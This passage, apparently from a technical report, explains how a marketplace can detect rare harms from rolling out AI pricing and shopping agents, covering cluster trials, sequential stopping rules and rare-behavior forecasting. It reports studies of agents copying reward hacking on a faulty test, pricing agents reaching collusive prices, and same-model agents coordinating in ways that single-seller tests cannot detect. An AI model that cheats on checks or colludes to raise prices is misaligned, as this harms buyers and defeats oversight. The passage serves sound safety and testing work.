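A platform can check whether it has enough clusters before it starts a rollout. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that the number of clusters per group must exceed the intracluster correlation, ρ, times the sample size that independent units would need. Here, each group would need more than 23.5 clusters at ρ = 0.0001 and more than 235 at ρ = 0.001.

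Hemming and colleagues apply the check to a planned trial of support workers for new mothers, with 20 midwifery teams in each group. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, the trial would have needed 385 women per group if their outcomes were independent. With ρ = 0.005, 22 women per team were enough. With ρ = 0.07, the product of 385 and ρ was about 27, which exceeds the 20 teams, so no number of women per team would have given 80% power. At that ρ, the smallest rise the trial could have detected was 12 points, with 189 women per team.

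At ρ = 0.001, the marketplace would have at most a 45% chance of detecting a doubling, however long it waited. It could reliably detect only a rise of 2.7-fold or more.

The second column of the table shows what such small correlations mean. A yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), and a share ρ of it lies between clusters. The standard deviation of the clusters' true harm rates, divided by their mean, is therefore

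√[ρ(1 − p)/p].

A spread of 1.0 could mean that half the clusters have 2 harms per 10,000 orders and the rest have none. A spread of 3.2 could mean that 1 cluster in 11 has 11 harms per 10,000 orders and the rest have none.

Medical data suggest that a design with 100 clusters per group could either succeed or fail at detecting a doubling. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* reports correlations of 0.005 to 0.007 within hospitals for three complications that affected 0.1% to 0.3% of the women studied. By the same formula, the spread between hospitals was 1.3 to 2.6 times the mean. If marketplace clusters varied as much, ρ would be between about 0.00017 and 0.0007. The design needs ρ to be below about 0.00042, which falls within that range. The hospital correlations also have wide confidence intervals.

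With fewer clusters, a trial may not reliably detect even large effects. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that five clusters per group cannot detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power if the intracluster correlation ρ is above 0.079. A doubling of serious harm is a much smaller effect, at 0.01 standard deviations.

The limit of 100/ρ assumes that clusters are the same size. If the standard deviation of their sizes equals the average size, the limit falls by half. The limit also assumes that ρ stays the same however long the test lasts. If a cluster's high harm rate comes from a shortage that ends after a week, a longer test averages out the shortage's effect.

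Nor does the limit apply to switchbacks like those of Pankratev, where the platform assigns the clusters again in every period.

The calculation also assumes that ρ is the same in both groups. Rutterford and colleagues point out that this suits an agent that adds the same amount of harm to every cluster. If the agent doubles each cluster's existing rate, the relative spread stays the same and ρ rises. For the first row of the table, the platform would then need about 3,900 orders per cluster instead of 3,100.

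### When spillover shrinks the difference

Spillover makes a rare harm harder to detect because it can shrink the difference between groups, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of that difference. For example, an agent might double serious harm at full rollout, from 1 to 2 per 10,000 orders, with half the increase coming from its direct effect and half from a spillover on all sellers. In the linear model, β and γ are then both 0.5 per 10,000 orders. If half the sellers have the agent, treated sellers have 1.75 harms per 10,000 orders and control sellers have 1.25. The difference is 0.5 instead of the full increase of 1, so each group needs about four times as many orders, 942,000 instead of 235,000.

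If a share s of the increase is spillover, the required sample is 1/(1 − s)² times as large as it would be without spillover. If s is 90%, the sample must be 100 times as large.

In the half-and-half case, a 1% canary would need about 47 days instead of 16. The wait triples instead of quadrupling because few sellers have the agent yet, so the canary gets little spillover and its harm count varies less by chance. Even after 47 days, the platform would predict about 50 extra harms a day at full rollout instead of 100.

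The platform therefore has to weigh the contrast it loses by randomizing single sellers against the precision it loses by randomizing clusters. If 70% of competition occurs within clusters, a cluster experiment would measure a difference of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. At ρ = 0.0001, it would need about 484,000 orders per group, roughly half as many as a test that randomizes single sellers. The two tests would need about the same number of orders at ρ ≈ 0.0002, assuming that orders from the same seller are otherwise independent. At ρ = 0.001, only the single-seller test could detect this agent, and it would still underestimate the harm.

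### When a few losses dominate

Counting harms gives a $100 overcharge the same weight as a $100,000 one. Comparing average losses takes size into account, but it fails when a few cases make up most of the total loss.

In a simple example, 99 out of 100 harms cost $100 each and the other costs $100,000, so the average loss per harm is $1,099. A 16-day canary with an agent that adds no harm has about 16 harms. There is an 85% chance that none of them is a $100,000 harm, in which case the average is $100. If exactly one is, the average is about $6,300. If an agent doubles the number of harms, there is still a 72% chance that the average is $100.

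Losses can also have a heavy tail, in which larger amounts become rarer only slowly. For example, the probability that a loss exceeds x dollars might be

(100/x)^1.5, for x of at least 100.

The average loss is then $300, but 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds $10,000, and the largest 1% of losses account for about 22% of the total. The variance is infinite, so the usual standard error is meaningless. The typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many harms instead of the usual four. If the exponent were 1 or less, there would be no finite average to estimate. Real losses have some upper limit, but a canary with 16 harms is far too small to locate it.

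The platform can count harms above several fixed amounts, such as $1,000 and $10,000, and test each count separately. Higher amounts take longer to test because fewer losses exceed them. The platform can also cap every loss at $1,000 before averaging. This makes the average vary less but assumes that the agent doesn't make the largest losses worse. An agent that replaces ten losses of $1,000 with one of $100,000 would appear to save $9,000 but would actually increase losses by $90,000.

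### Ways to shorten the wait

Precursors are frequent events that tend to come before a harm. For example, if 1% of orders normally cost more than 1.5 times the usual price and the agent doubles that share, the canary can detect the change after about 1,500 orders, which takes less than four hours.

Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024), in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, used a similar idea at the video platform ShareChat. They looked for metrics that respond quickly and agree with the company's main long-term goal. Three of them, covering daily users, users who engage with videos and time spent, had never shown a statistically significant change in the wrong direction in past experiments with known results. Using all three together, with a correction for multiple tests, cut the required sample by a factor of 3.5 compared with using the daily-user metric alone.

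Measuring a precursor in place of the harm works only if the new agent preserves the link between them. An agent that rarely charges 1.5 times the usual price but occasionally misplaces a decimal point would improve the precursor while making the harm worse. ShareChat had hundreds of past experiments, but few marketplaces know the true effect of many releases on a rare harm. Even if the precursor correctly predicted whether the harm would rise or fall in all of 50 past releases, it could still be wrong in up to 6% of cases by the rule of three.

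Targeted review helps when people have to read an order's records to recognize the harm. If 80% of serious harms occur in the 1% of orders that a risk model rates riskiest, reviewers can read those 100 canary orders a day and a larger sample of equally risky control orders. They would need about 20 days to detect a doubling, slightly longer than with a complete count, but would read about 2,000 canary orders instead of 157,000. The method depends on the new agent causing harm in the same kinds of orders as the old one. If it causes harm elsewhere, reviewers would have little chance of noticing. Even if they read 1,000 of the supposedly safe orders and found no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate in those orders would still be 30 per 10,000.

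Data from before the release can raise the limit on a cluster experiment by accounting for clusters that were already bad. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the design effect by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a cluster's measured results before and after the release. When different orders make up the two periods,

r = mρ/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] × c,

where c is the correlation between the cluster's true rates in the two periods. At ρ = 0.001, 100 clusters per group could not detect a doubling at all. If c is 0.9, they can do it with about 7,300 orders per cluster before the release and 7,300 after it, or a day and a half of each. If c is below about 0.76, they still cannot.

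The same adjustment helps less where clusters differ less. At ρ = 0.0001, it reduces the required sample by only about 5%, because earlier harm counts mostly reflect chance. Subtracting each cluster's earlier rate instead would increase the required sample by more than half. The adjustment also fails if conditions change, for example when a holiday rush moves shortages to clusters that used to have plenty of stock.

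A platform can pool canary orders from several releases. Ten versions of an agent with 20,000 canary orders each provide 200,000 in total, enough to detect a doubling if every version doubles the harm. If only one version does, the pooled rate rises by 10%, and the platform would need about 8.6 million orders to detect the increase.

Pooling is better suited to harm that builds up over several updates. If ten successive updates each raise the harm rate by 7%, the rate nearly doubles, but a 1% canary would need more than four years to detect any one increase. The platform could detect the total increase by keeping some sellers on the original version throughout. This assumes that the original version still behaves as it did, which it may not if both versions learn from the same data.

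An absolute event limit requires no comparison. For example, the platform might stop the release if the canary has five or more serious harms in one day. A harmless agent would trigger this rule about 6% of the time over 16 days. The rule would catch an agent that raises harm tenfold on the first day 97% of the time, but it would miss one that doubles harm 42% of the time over the same 16 days. Like other absolute measures, the rule depends on a steady background rate, and it covers only the canary's own orders.

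### Forecasting harms from near-misses and repeated sampling

Near-misses can help estimate a harm that is too rare to count. In a market without the agent, 100 of every 10,000 orders might overcharge the buyer by more than $10, 10 by more than $100 and 1 by more than $1,000. Each count is a tenth of the one before. If the agent leaves the first count at 100 but raises the second to 14, the ratio becomes about a seventh, and applying it again gives an estimate of 2 overcharges above $1,000, twice the original number. The canary could detect the rise from 10 to 14 in about a week, compared with 16 days for the rise from 1 to 2. The estimate fails if the largest overcharges have a different cause from the smaller ones. For example, a currency error can turn a $20 price into $2,000 without also causing overcharges of around $100.

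An agent built on a language model allows another approach, because its maker can give it the same task thousands of times without exposing any buyers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability that a given request produces a harmful response. They estimate this probability for each test request, keep the ten highest values and extrapolate to a much larger number of requests. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

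−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b),

where the researchers estimate the constants C and b from the test.

For instance, a company might test a shopping agent in 1,000 situations and find that Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. When n rises tenfold, −ln Q(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold rise, Q(1,000,000) is about 0.054. The riskiest situation in one day's million orders would then have roughly a 5% chance of going wrong, compared with about 0.1% for the riskiest ones in the test.

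Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results. An error of up to a factor of ten is far too large for a guardrail that must distinguish 1 harm per 10,000 orders from 1.5. Forecasts based on ten values also vary with the choice of test requests.

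Estimating a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes many attempts. If the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance of seeing at least one in 500 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of attempts needed. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. In the simplest case, the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and each harmful response has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 attempts are then harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. In the paper's tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

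Their results also show that testing each request only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For another model, Phi-4, a small change in the wording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

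The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on how closely the test situations match real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but buyers and sellers will phrase requests in ways the company didn't anticipate, and some will try to manipulate the agent. The method of Angell and colleagues also requires a reliable judge of what counts as harmful and access to the model's weights, which a marketplace usually lacks for outside shopping agents. Their experiments covered single answers from fairly small models, not negotiations or purchases with many steps.

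Neither method can forecast a harm that arises from the market itself, such as the afternoon shortage of cheap kettles.

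## Harms that appear only when many agents are released

Testing a single agent, even thousands of times, can't reveal a harm that takes two agents to produce. Two pricing agents might each compete normally with human sellers but keep prices high when they face each other. An agent might also copy cheating it sees in other agents' work. These harms can be almost absent from a small canary release and then grow much faster than the number of agents as the rollout expands.

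### When harm takes two agents

Suppose each seller in the example marketplace has one close rival, and the pricing agent causes serious harm only when both sellers have it. If the platform gives the agent to a random share s of sellers, both members of a pair have it with probability s². More generally, a harm that requires k agents to meet grows as sᵏ.

The table assumes, as before, that a full rollout would add 100 serious harms a day. The last column gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between treated and control sellers, if orders are independent.

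| Treated share | Extra harms a day if one agent is enough | Extra harms a day if it takes two | Treated sellers' rate per 10,000 orders | Days to detect the two-agent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 80,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 95 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 2.00 | No control group |

When 1% of sellers have the agent, it causes one extra serious harm every 100 days, and the platform would need 219 years to detect the difference between treated and control sellers. At 10%, ten times as many agents cause 100 times as many extra harms. The difference between treated and control sellers widens here as the share grows, whereas in the linear model it is the same at every share.

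Some harms begin only when most of the sellers in a group have the agent. If five sellers offer the same kettle, prices might stay high only when at least three of them have the agent. If the agent is assigned at random, about 1 in 100,000 groups of five will have at least three sellers with it when 1% of all sellers have it. That rises to 0.9% of groups when 10% of sellers have it, and to half of groups when 50% do.

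The platform can make agents meet sooner by assigning rival sellers to the rollout together. If it treats 1% of pairs instead of 1% of individual sellers, two agents meet in 1% of pairs instead of 0.01%. The canary's harm rate is then 2 per 10,000 orders, and the platform can detect the increase in about 16 days. The platform must know which sellers are rivals, and larger groups reduce precision, as in all cluster designs.

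### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The best-known evidence that pricing algorithms can jointly harm buyers comes from simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning to estimate the long-run profit from each price they could charge, given the prices in the previous round, and corrected these estimates with experience. The algorithms often settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they exchanged no messages. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews this research.

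The agents kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Suppose two sellers buy kettles for $20 each and can charge $40 or $50. Each day, 60 buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Your price | Rival charges $50 | Rival charges $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $900 profit a day | $0 |
| $40 | $1,200 | $600 |

If both sellers charge $50, either can gain $300 a day by cutting its price. If the rival responds the next day by charging $40 for a week, the seller that cut its price gains $300 once and then loses $300 a day for seven days. The cut would be profitable if a human rival took two weeks to notice it, because 14 days of gains exceed seven days of losses. Fast algorithms can therefore sustain high prices that slower sellers could not, but only if both sellers respond to price cuts this way.

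Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that other studies have obtained high prices with language-model agents. They put the price increases in research on algorithmic collusion at about 22%, falling to 7% to 10% when the agents differ. The three models in Andon Labs' vending-machine games did not collude, but each came from a different company. A full rollout of one pricing agent would give every seller the same model.

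Critics doubt that these simulations describe real markets. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning agents stopped colluding when they explored enough, and other work in which collusion collapsed when agents moved to a market they had not trained in. There is also little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that it was difficult for all agents to earn high profits when their learning settings differed. But somewhat more complex agents, which also learned to model their rivals, reached high prices more reliably.

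### High prices by accident

Agents can also arrive at high prices without learning to punish rivals. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies simple learning algorithms whose only inputs are their own choices and profits. The algorithms have no information that a rival exists, so they can't reward or punish one.

In the kettle example, suppose two identical algorithms both charge $50 on the first day and $40 on the second. Each earns $900 and then $600, so both rate $50 as the better price. Because they always change their prices together, neither ever records the $1,200 it would earn by undercutting the other. If one algorithm's rival instead chose between the two prices at random, $50 would earn that algorithm an average of $450 and $40 would earn it $900, so it would learn to charge $40.

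Douglas and colleagues proved that two identical algorithms always end up with high prices if they make no random choices, but never do in the long run if they keep making enough random choices. Algorithms that gradually stop exploring at random sometimes end up with high prices. A small amount of randomness, such as choosing at random between two equally good prices, may not be enough to prevent high prices.

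Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Demiroglu notes that Calvano and colleagues attribute high prices among algorithms without memory to a failure to learn. The distinction can determine whether a court finds that sellers broke the law, but buyers pay $50 in either case.

Accidental collusion is especially hard for a platform to detect in a canary. During the canary, a seller with the agent usually faces a rival who sets prices independently, so the agent learns to charge $40 and its buyers save money. After a full rollout, both sellers have the same agent with the same settings, and both can end up charging $50, even though the canary showed buyers saving money.

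### German fuel stations

The strongest field evidence comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

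Nobody published a list of stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team measured how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

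Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, because headquarters may have helped pay for it. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. The often-quoted figure of 28% for markets with two stations comes from an earlier working paper.

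Where every station used the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This pattern resembles the punishment in the simulations. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software makers or fuel brands.

Grondin and colleagues object that such studies can't separate the effects of collusion from those of better pricing software introduced at the same time. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which weakens this objection, because better software should have helped those stations too. Other explanations remain possible, however. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) analyzes a market in which simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion.

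A small canary would probably have missed the effect. If a software maker had given its product to a random 10% of stations, both stations would have had it in only 1% of two-station markets, and all three in only 0.1% of three-station markets. In almost all the remaining markets with a station using the software, the research suggests that margins would not have risen.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

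Agents can learn harmful behavior from each other without competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Honest agents could still submit correct code or report the fault.

When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested the agent alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often it would cheat in a team.

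Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest work. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later.

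The planted cheater had only six neighbors, so many of the early cheats must have started elsewhere. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. So some neighbors may have cheated for the same reason, not because one copied the other. The team experiments give stronger evidence of copying because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

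Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not last in the networks, where every agent followed the rule on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to agents that sell goods.

A similar process in a marketplace would have a threshold. Suppose six other sellers see each false product claim, and a seller's agent copies it a third of the time, while human sellers never do. At a treated share of s, each false claim leads to an average of 6 × s × 1/3 = 2s copies. If s is below 50%, each claim produces less than one copy on average, and the chain dies out after a total of about

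1/(1 − 2s)

claims, including the first. That is 1.02 claims at a treated share of 1%, 1.25 at 10% and 5 at 40%. Above 50%, each claim produces more than one copy, and false claims can spread through much of the market. A platform that stopped its tests at 10% would see almost no spread.

Rejecting bad behavior may not stop agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A marketplace that takes down a false listing should therefore also remove it from any record that other agents read. Warnings helped more than rejection. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when honest agents warned others about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

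### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon may already have profited from the way its algorithm interacted with those of its rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleges that the company used a secret algorithm called Project Nessie to make other online stores raise their prices. Amazon disputes this.

According to the FTC, Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other stores' algorithms followed its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price." Its Nessie algorithm then predicted which rivals would follow an increase on a given product. Amazon raised the price where a rival was likely to follow and kept the increase if the rival did. It considered the risk of temporarily charging more than a rival worth taking if rivals followed at least 20% of the time.

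A simple example shows how such a low success rate could be profitable. Suppose an increase that nobody follows costs the store $160 before it restores the old price a day later, while an increase that a rival follows brings in an extra $330 a day for 30 days, or $9,900. At a 20% success rate, the average gain per attempt is

0.2 × $9,900 − 0.8 × $160 = $1,852.

The FTC says Amazon used Nessie to set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought in April 2018, for a total of almost $194 million. According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that the project generated more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 through 2018. That figure excludes any extra money that shoppers paid at other stores.

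Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, according to the complaint. This resembles a switchback, but Amazon didn't choose the periods at random. It paused Nessie during the holiday season and its Prime Day sale, when it expected more attention from the media and customers, and sometimes used it more widely afterward. Comparing prices with Nessie on and off would therefore mix Nessie's effect with seasonal changes. If other stores kept their higher prices during the pauses, the comparison would also miss part of the harm.

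Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told GeekWire that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. He said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon scrapped it because it didn't work as intended after running for a few years on some products. The FTC says Amazon paused the project in 2019 because of regulatory scrutiny and later considered using it again.

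No court has yet decided which account is correct. In an order unsealed in October 2024, Judge John H. Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. In March 2025, the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims over the price-raising project, according to Law360.

The FTC's own claim is part of a wider antitrust case, which Chun has set for trial without a jury on March 29, 2027. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, both sides filed answers to each other's latest requests on November 25, 2026, and replies are due on December 23. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California case against Amazon should also push back this trial.

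### Coordination that one seller's prices can't reveal

Platforms and regulators often look for collusion by checking whether a seller's prices are unusually high. Xu and colleagues proved that this kind of test can't detect agents that coordinate the timing of their high prices without changing how often each agent charges them.

The two kettle sellers from the earlier example might each charge $40 on half of all days and $50 on the other half. Buyers choose the cheaper kettle.

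| How the two prices move | Days when both charge $50 | Average price buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | $42.50 |
| Always together | 50% | $45.00 |
| Always opposite | 0% | $40.00 |

Each seller's own prices look the same in every row, so a test of those prices with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag a coordinated seller 5% of the time, as often as an independent one, however many days of data it uses. The same reasoning applies to the auctions Xu and colleagues studied, in which bidders can lower the winning price by bidding high together and low together.

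The proof requires the agents to coordinate on a new random signal each round. If the signal lasts several rounds, each agent's own prices also show unusual runs of high or low values, which a test of one seller can detect.

Agents can coordinate in this way without exchanging messages, because two copies of the same model may respond similarly to the same information. Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models from 19 developers in simulated auctions, using three sets of instructions for each model. They removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and measured the correlation between what remained. At a low-randomness setting, the correlation was 0.053 for two agents running the same model and 0.0001 for agents running different models. The same-model correlation fell to about zero as the researchers made the agents' responses more random.

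Joint tests look at several sellers' prices together. In the kettle example, a test that counts how often both sellers charge $50 on the same day would soon reveal the pattern. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, tests of pairs of bidders detected coordination almost every time, while tests of single bidders did no better than chance.

But honest sellers' prices also move together. The researchers examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. To keep false alarms at 5%, a test that compared pairs of bidders could flag only correlations above a threshold, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 depending on how they filtered the data. More data didn't lower this threshold because the correlations between honest bidders were real, not random errors.

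A correlation of 0.053 would be far too small to detect in such a market. The bidders in that market didn't use language models, so the comparison shows only how difficult detection could be. Small correlations also do less damage. The researchers estimated that two bidders coordinating at a correlation of about 0.5 would cost the sellers 0.46% of their revenue, and that five would cost them 4.6%, so this harm also grows faster than the number of agents.

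Even a strong correlation doesn't prove a conspiracy, because some operators lawfully run several bidding accounts. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting how many independent decision-makers a market has. When they grouped accounts known to share an owner, they found that 40 bidding accounts on one day belonged to 23 operators. A marketplace could similarly count how many of its sellers rely on the same pricing model.

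Unlike an outside auditor, a platform that controls an agent's release can give the agent to all the sellers in some markets and none in others, then compare the prices that buyers pay. Honest sellers' prices move together in both groups, so this background correlation tends to balance out if markets are assigned at random. In the kettle example, the platform would see the average price paid rise from $42.50 to $45, even though each seller's list prices have the same distribution as before.

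### Varying the treated share across markets

To learn how harm grows as adoption spreads, the platform can treat a different share of participants in each market, a design called randomized saturation. Demiroglu describes this as an old idea in research on experimental design, and Baird and colleagues analyzed it in 2018. Munro, Kuang and Wager showed in 2025 that when spillovers travel through prices, estimating the effect of a full rollout requires variation across disconnected markets.

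The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the marketplace into markets that trade little with each other, such as cities for restaurant meals.
2. Randomly assign each market a treated share, for example 25%, 50% or 75%.
3. Within each market, randomly choose that share of sellers and give them the agent.
4. Measure the average harm among treated and control sellers in each market.
5. Compare treated with control sellers within markets to estimate the direct effect β, and compare markets with different shares to estimate the spillover γ.

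Random assignment matters both across markets and within them. In Demiroglu's simulation, the treated share varied across markets, but estimates of the full-rollout effect in markets with eight firms were still about 25% too low when firms' costs and past profits strongly influenced which firms received the subsidy.

Suppose the platform runs this experiment and finds the following rates of serious harm per 10,000 orders.

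| Treated share | Control sellers | Treated sellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.72 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 1.46 | 1.84 | 0.38 |

The average difference gives β = (0.38 + 0.44 + 0.38)/3 = 0.40. Control sellers don't have the agent, so their rate rises only because of spillovers. When the shares are equally spaced and each covers the same number of markets, the slope of the best-fitting line depends only on the lowest and highest shares:

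γ = (1.46 − 1.16)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.60.

Treated sellers' rates give the same slope, (1.84 − 1.54)/0.50 = 0.60. The estimated effect of a full rollout is β + γ = 1.00, or 100 extra serious harms a day.

The middle share helps show whether the relationship is a straight line. If harm occurs only when two agents meet, the rate for control sellers stays at 1.00 while the rate for treated sellers rises from 1.25 to 1.50 and then 1.75. Because the difference grows with the share, the platform should fit a separate line to each group. Extending the treated line to 100% gives a rate of 2.00, and extending the control line to 0% gives 1.00. The difference is 1.00, which is the correct effect.

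A cautious platform might try shares of only 10%, 20% and 30%. The two-agent harm then raises the average rate across all sellers in a market to 1.01, 1.04 and 1.09. A single straight line through these averages has a slope of (1.09 − 1.01)/0.20 = 0.40, so the platform would predict 40 extra harms a day instead of 100. Separate lines would still give the right answer here. But if harm needed three agents to meet, they would predict 79 extra harms instead of 100, even with shares of 25%, 50% and 75%.

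A line fitted to the experiment's results cannot predict a harm that starts only above the highest share of sellers tested. For example, if at most half of sellers had the agent, the experiment would miss false claims that begin to spread only above that share. To find such a harm before a full rollout, the platform must give the agent to every seller in at least a few markets. It should also keep some markets without the agent for direct comparison.

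That makes randomized saturation more dangerous than a canary. If the experiment in the table covered the whole marketplace, it would cause about 50 extra serious harms a day. After the usual small canary, the platform should run the experiment in no more markets than necessary.

### Too few markets, or rivals elsewhere

As in a cluster experiment, the number of markets limits the precision of the estimate, however many orders each one has. In the linear model, the platform can estimate the full-rollout effect from the slope of the average harm rate across markets. The standard error of that slope is approximately

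σ/√(J × v),

where J is the number of markets, σ is the standard deviation of their harm rates apart from the agent's effect, and v is the variance of the treated shares.

Suppose σ is 0.5 per 10,000 orders and the shares are 25%, 50% and 75%, so v is 1/24. With six markets, the standard error is 1.0, as large as the effect the platform wants to detect. The platform would need 48 markets for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

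More extreme shares reduce the number of markets needed. If every seller has the agent in half the markets and no seller has it in the other half, v rises to 1/4, and eight markets give the same standard error as 48 did before. In practice, the platform would need a few more because the usual significance threshold is too lenient with so few markets. It also couldn't tell from this design at what share the harm begins.

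Some goods have only one market. If sellers ship kettles nationwide, sellers in every city compete with each other, so treating a different share of sellers in each city doesn't create different levels of competition. A shared model can connect markets in the same way. In either case, the platform can vary the treated share only over time, which mixes the agent's effect with seasonal changes and carryover.

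Rivals on other sites create a different problem because the platform doesn't control whether they have the agent. Suppose half of each seller's rivals trade elsewhere without the agent. Even if the platform gives it to all its own sellers, only half of their rivals will have it. With β = 0.40 and γ = 0.60, the platform would measure an effect of 0.40 + 0.60/2 = 0.70, or 70 extra serious harms a day. If the other sites later released the same agent, the number would rise to 100, even though the platform had changed nothing.

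If rivals elsewhere already use algorithms that follow price increases, as the FTC alleges in the case of Nessie, the harm can start much earlier. Even the first seller in the canary then faces an algorithm, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the treated share instead of its square. The canary is therefore more likely to reveal overcharging by its own sellers. But some of the harm falls on buyers at other stores, and the platform has no record of what they paid.

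## Setting the ramp, the stopping rule and the rollback

A harm that grows with the square of the treated share can be negligible at one stage of a rollout and serious at the next, so a platform has to decide repeatedly whether to widen the release, hold it or reverse it. It needs a test it can run every day, a rule for the size of the next stage, and a way to withdraw the agent.

### Checking the results every day

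If the platform runs an ordinary test at the 5% level at the end of each day for 16 days and stops at the first significant result, a harmless agent triggers an alarm about 23% of the time instead of 5%, because a large difference could arise by chance on any of those days. If the platform kept testing indefinitely, it would eventually roll back every release, including the harmless ones.

A sequential test limits the total false-alarm rate however often the platform looks. The simplest kind compares how probable the results would be under two hypotheses. In the 1% canary of the marketplace with 20,000 sellers, a harmless agent averages one serious harm a day and an agent that doubles harm averages two. After n days with K harms in total, the ratio of the two probabilities is

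2ᴷ × e^(−n).

The ratio starts at 1, doubles with each harm and shrinks steadily over time. If the agent is harmless, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount never changes. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. So if the platform stops the release when the ratio reaches 20, it reverses a harmless agent's release at most 5% of the time, even if it checks after every order.

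| Days | Expected harms, harmless agent | Expected harms, doubled | Total that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 34 |

An agent that doubles harm triggers this alarm after about nine days on average. An agent that raises harm by half takes almost three months to trigger it, because the test is designed to detect a doubling.

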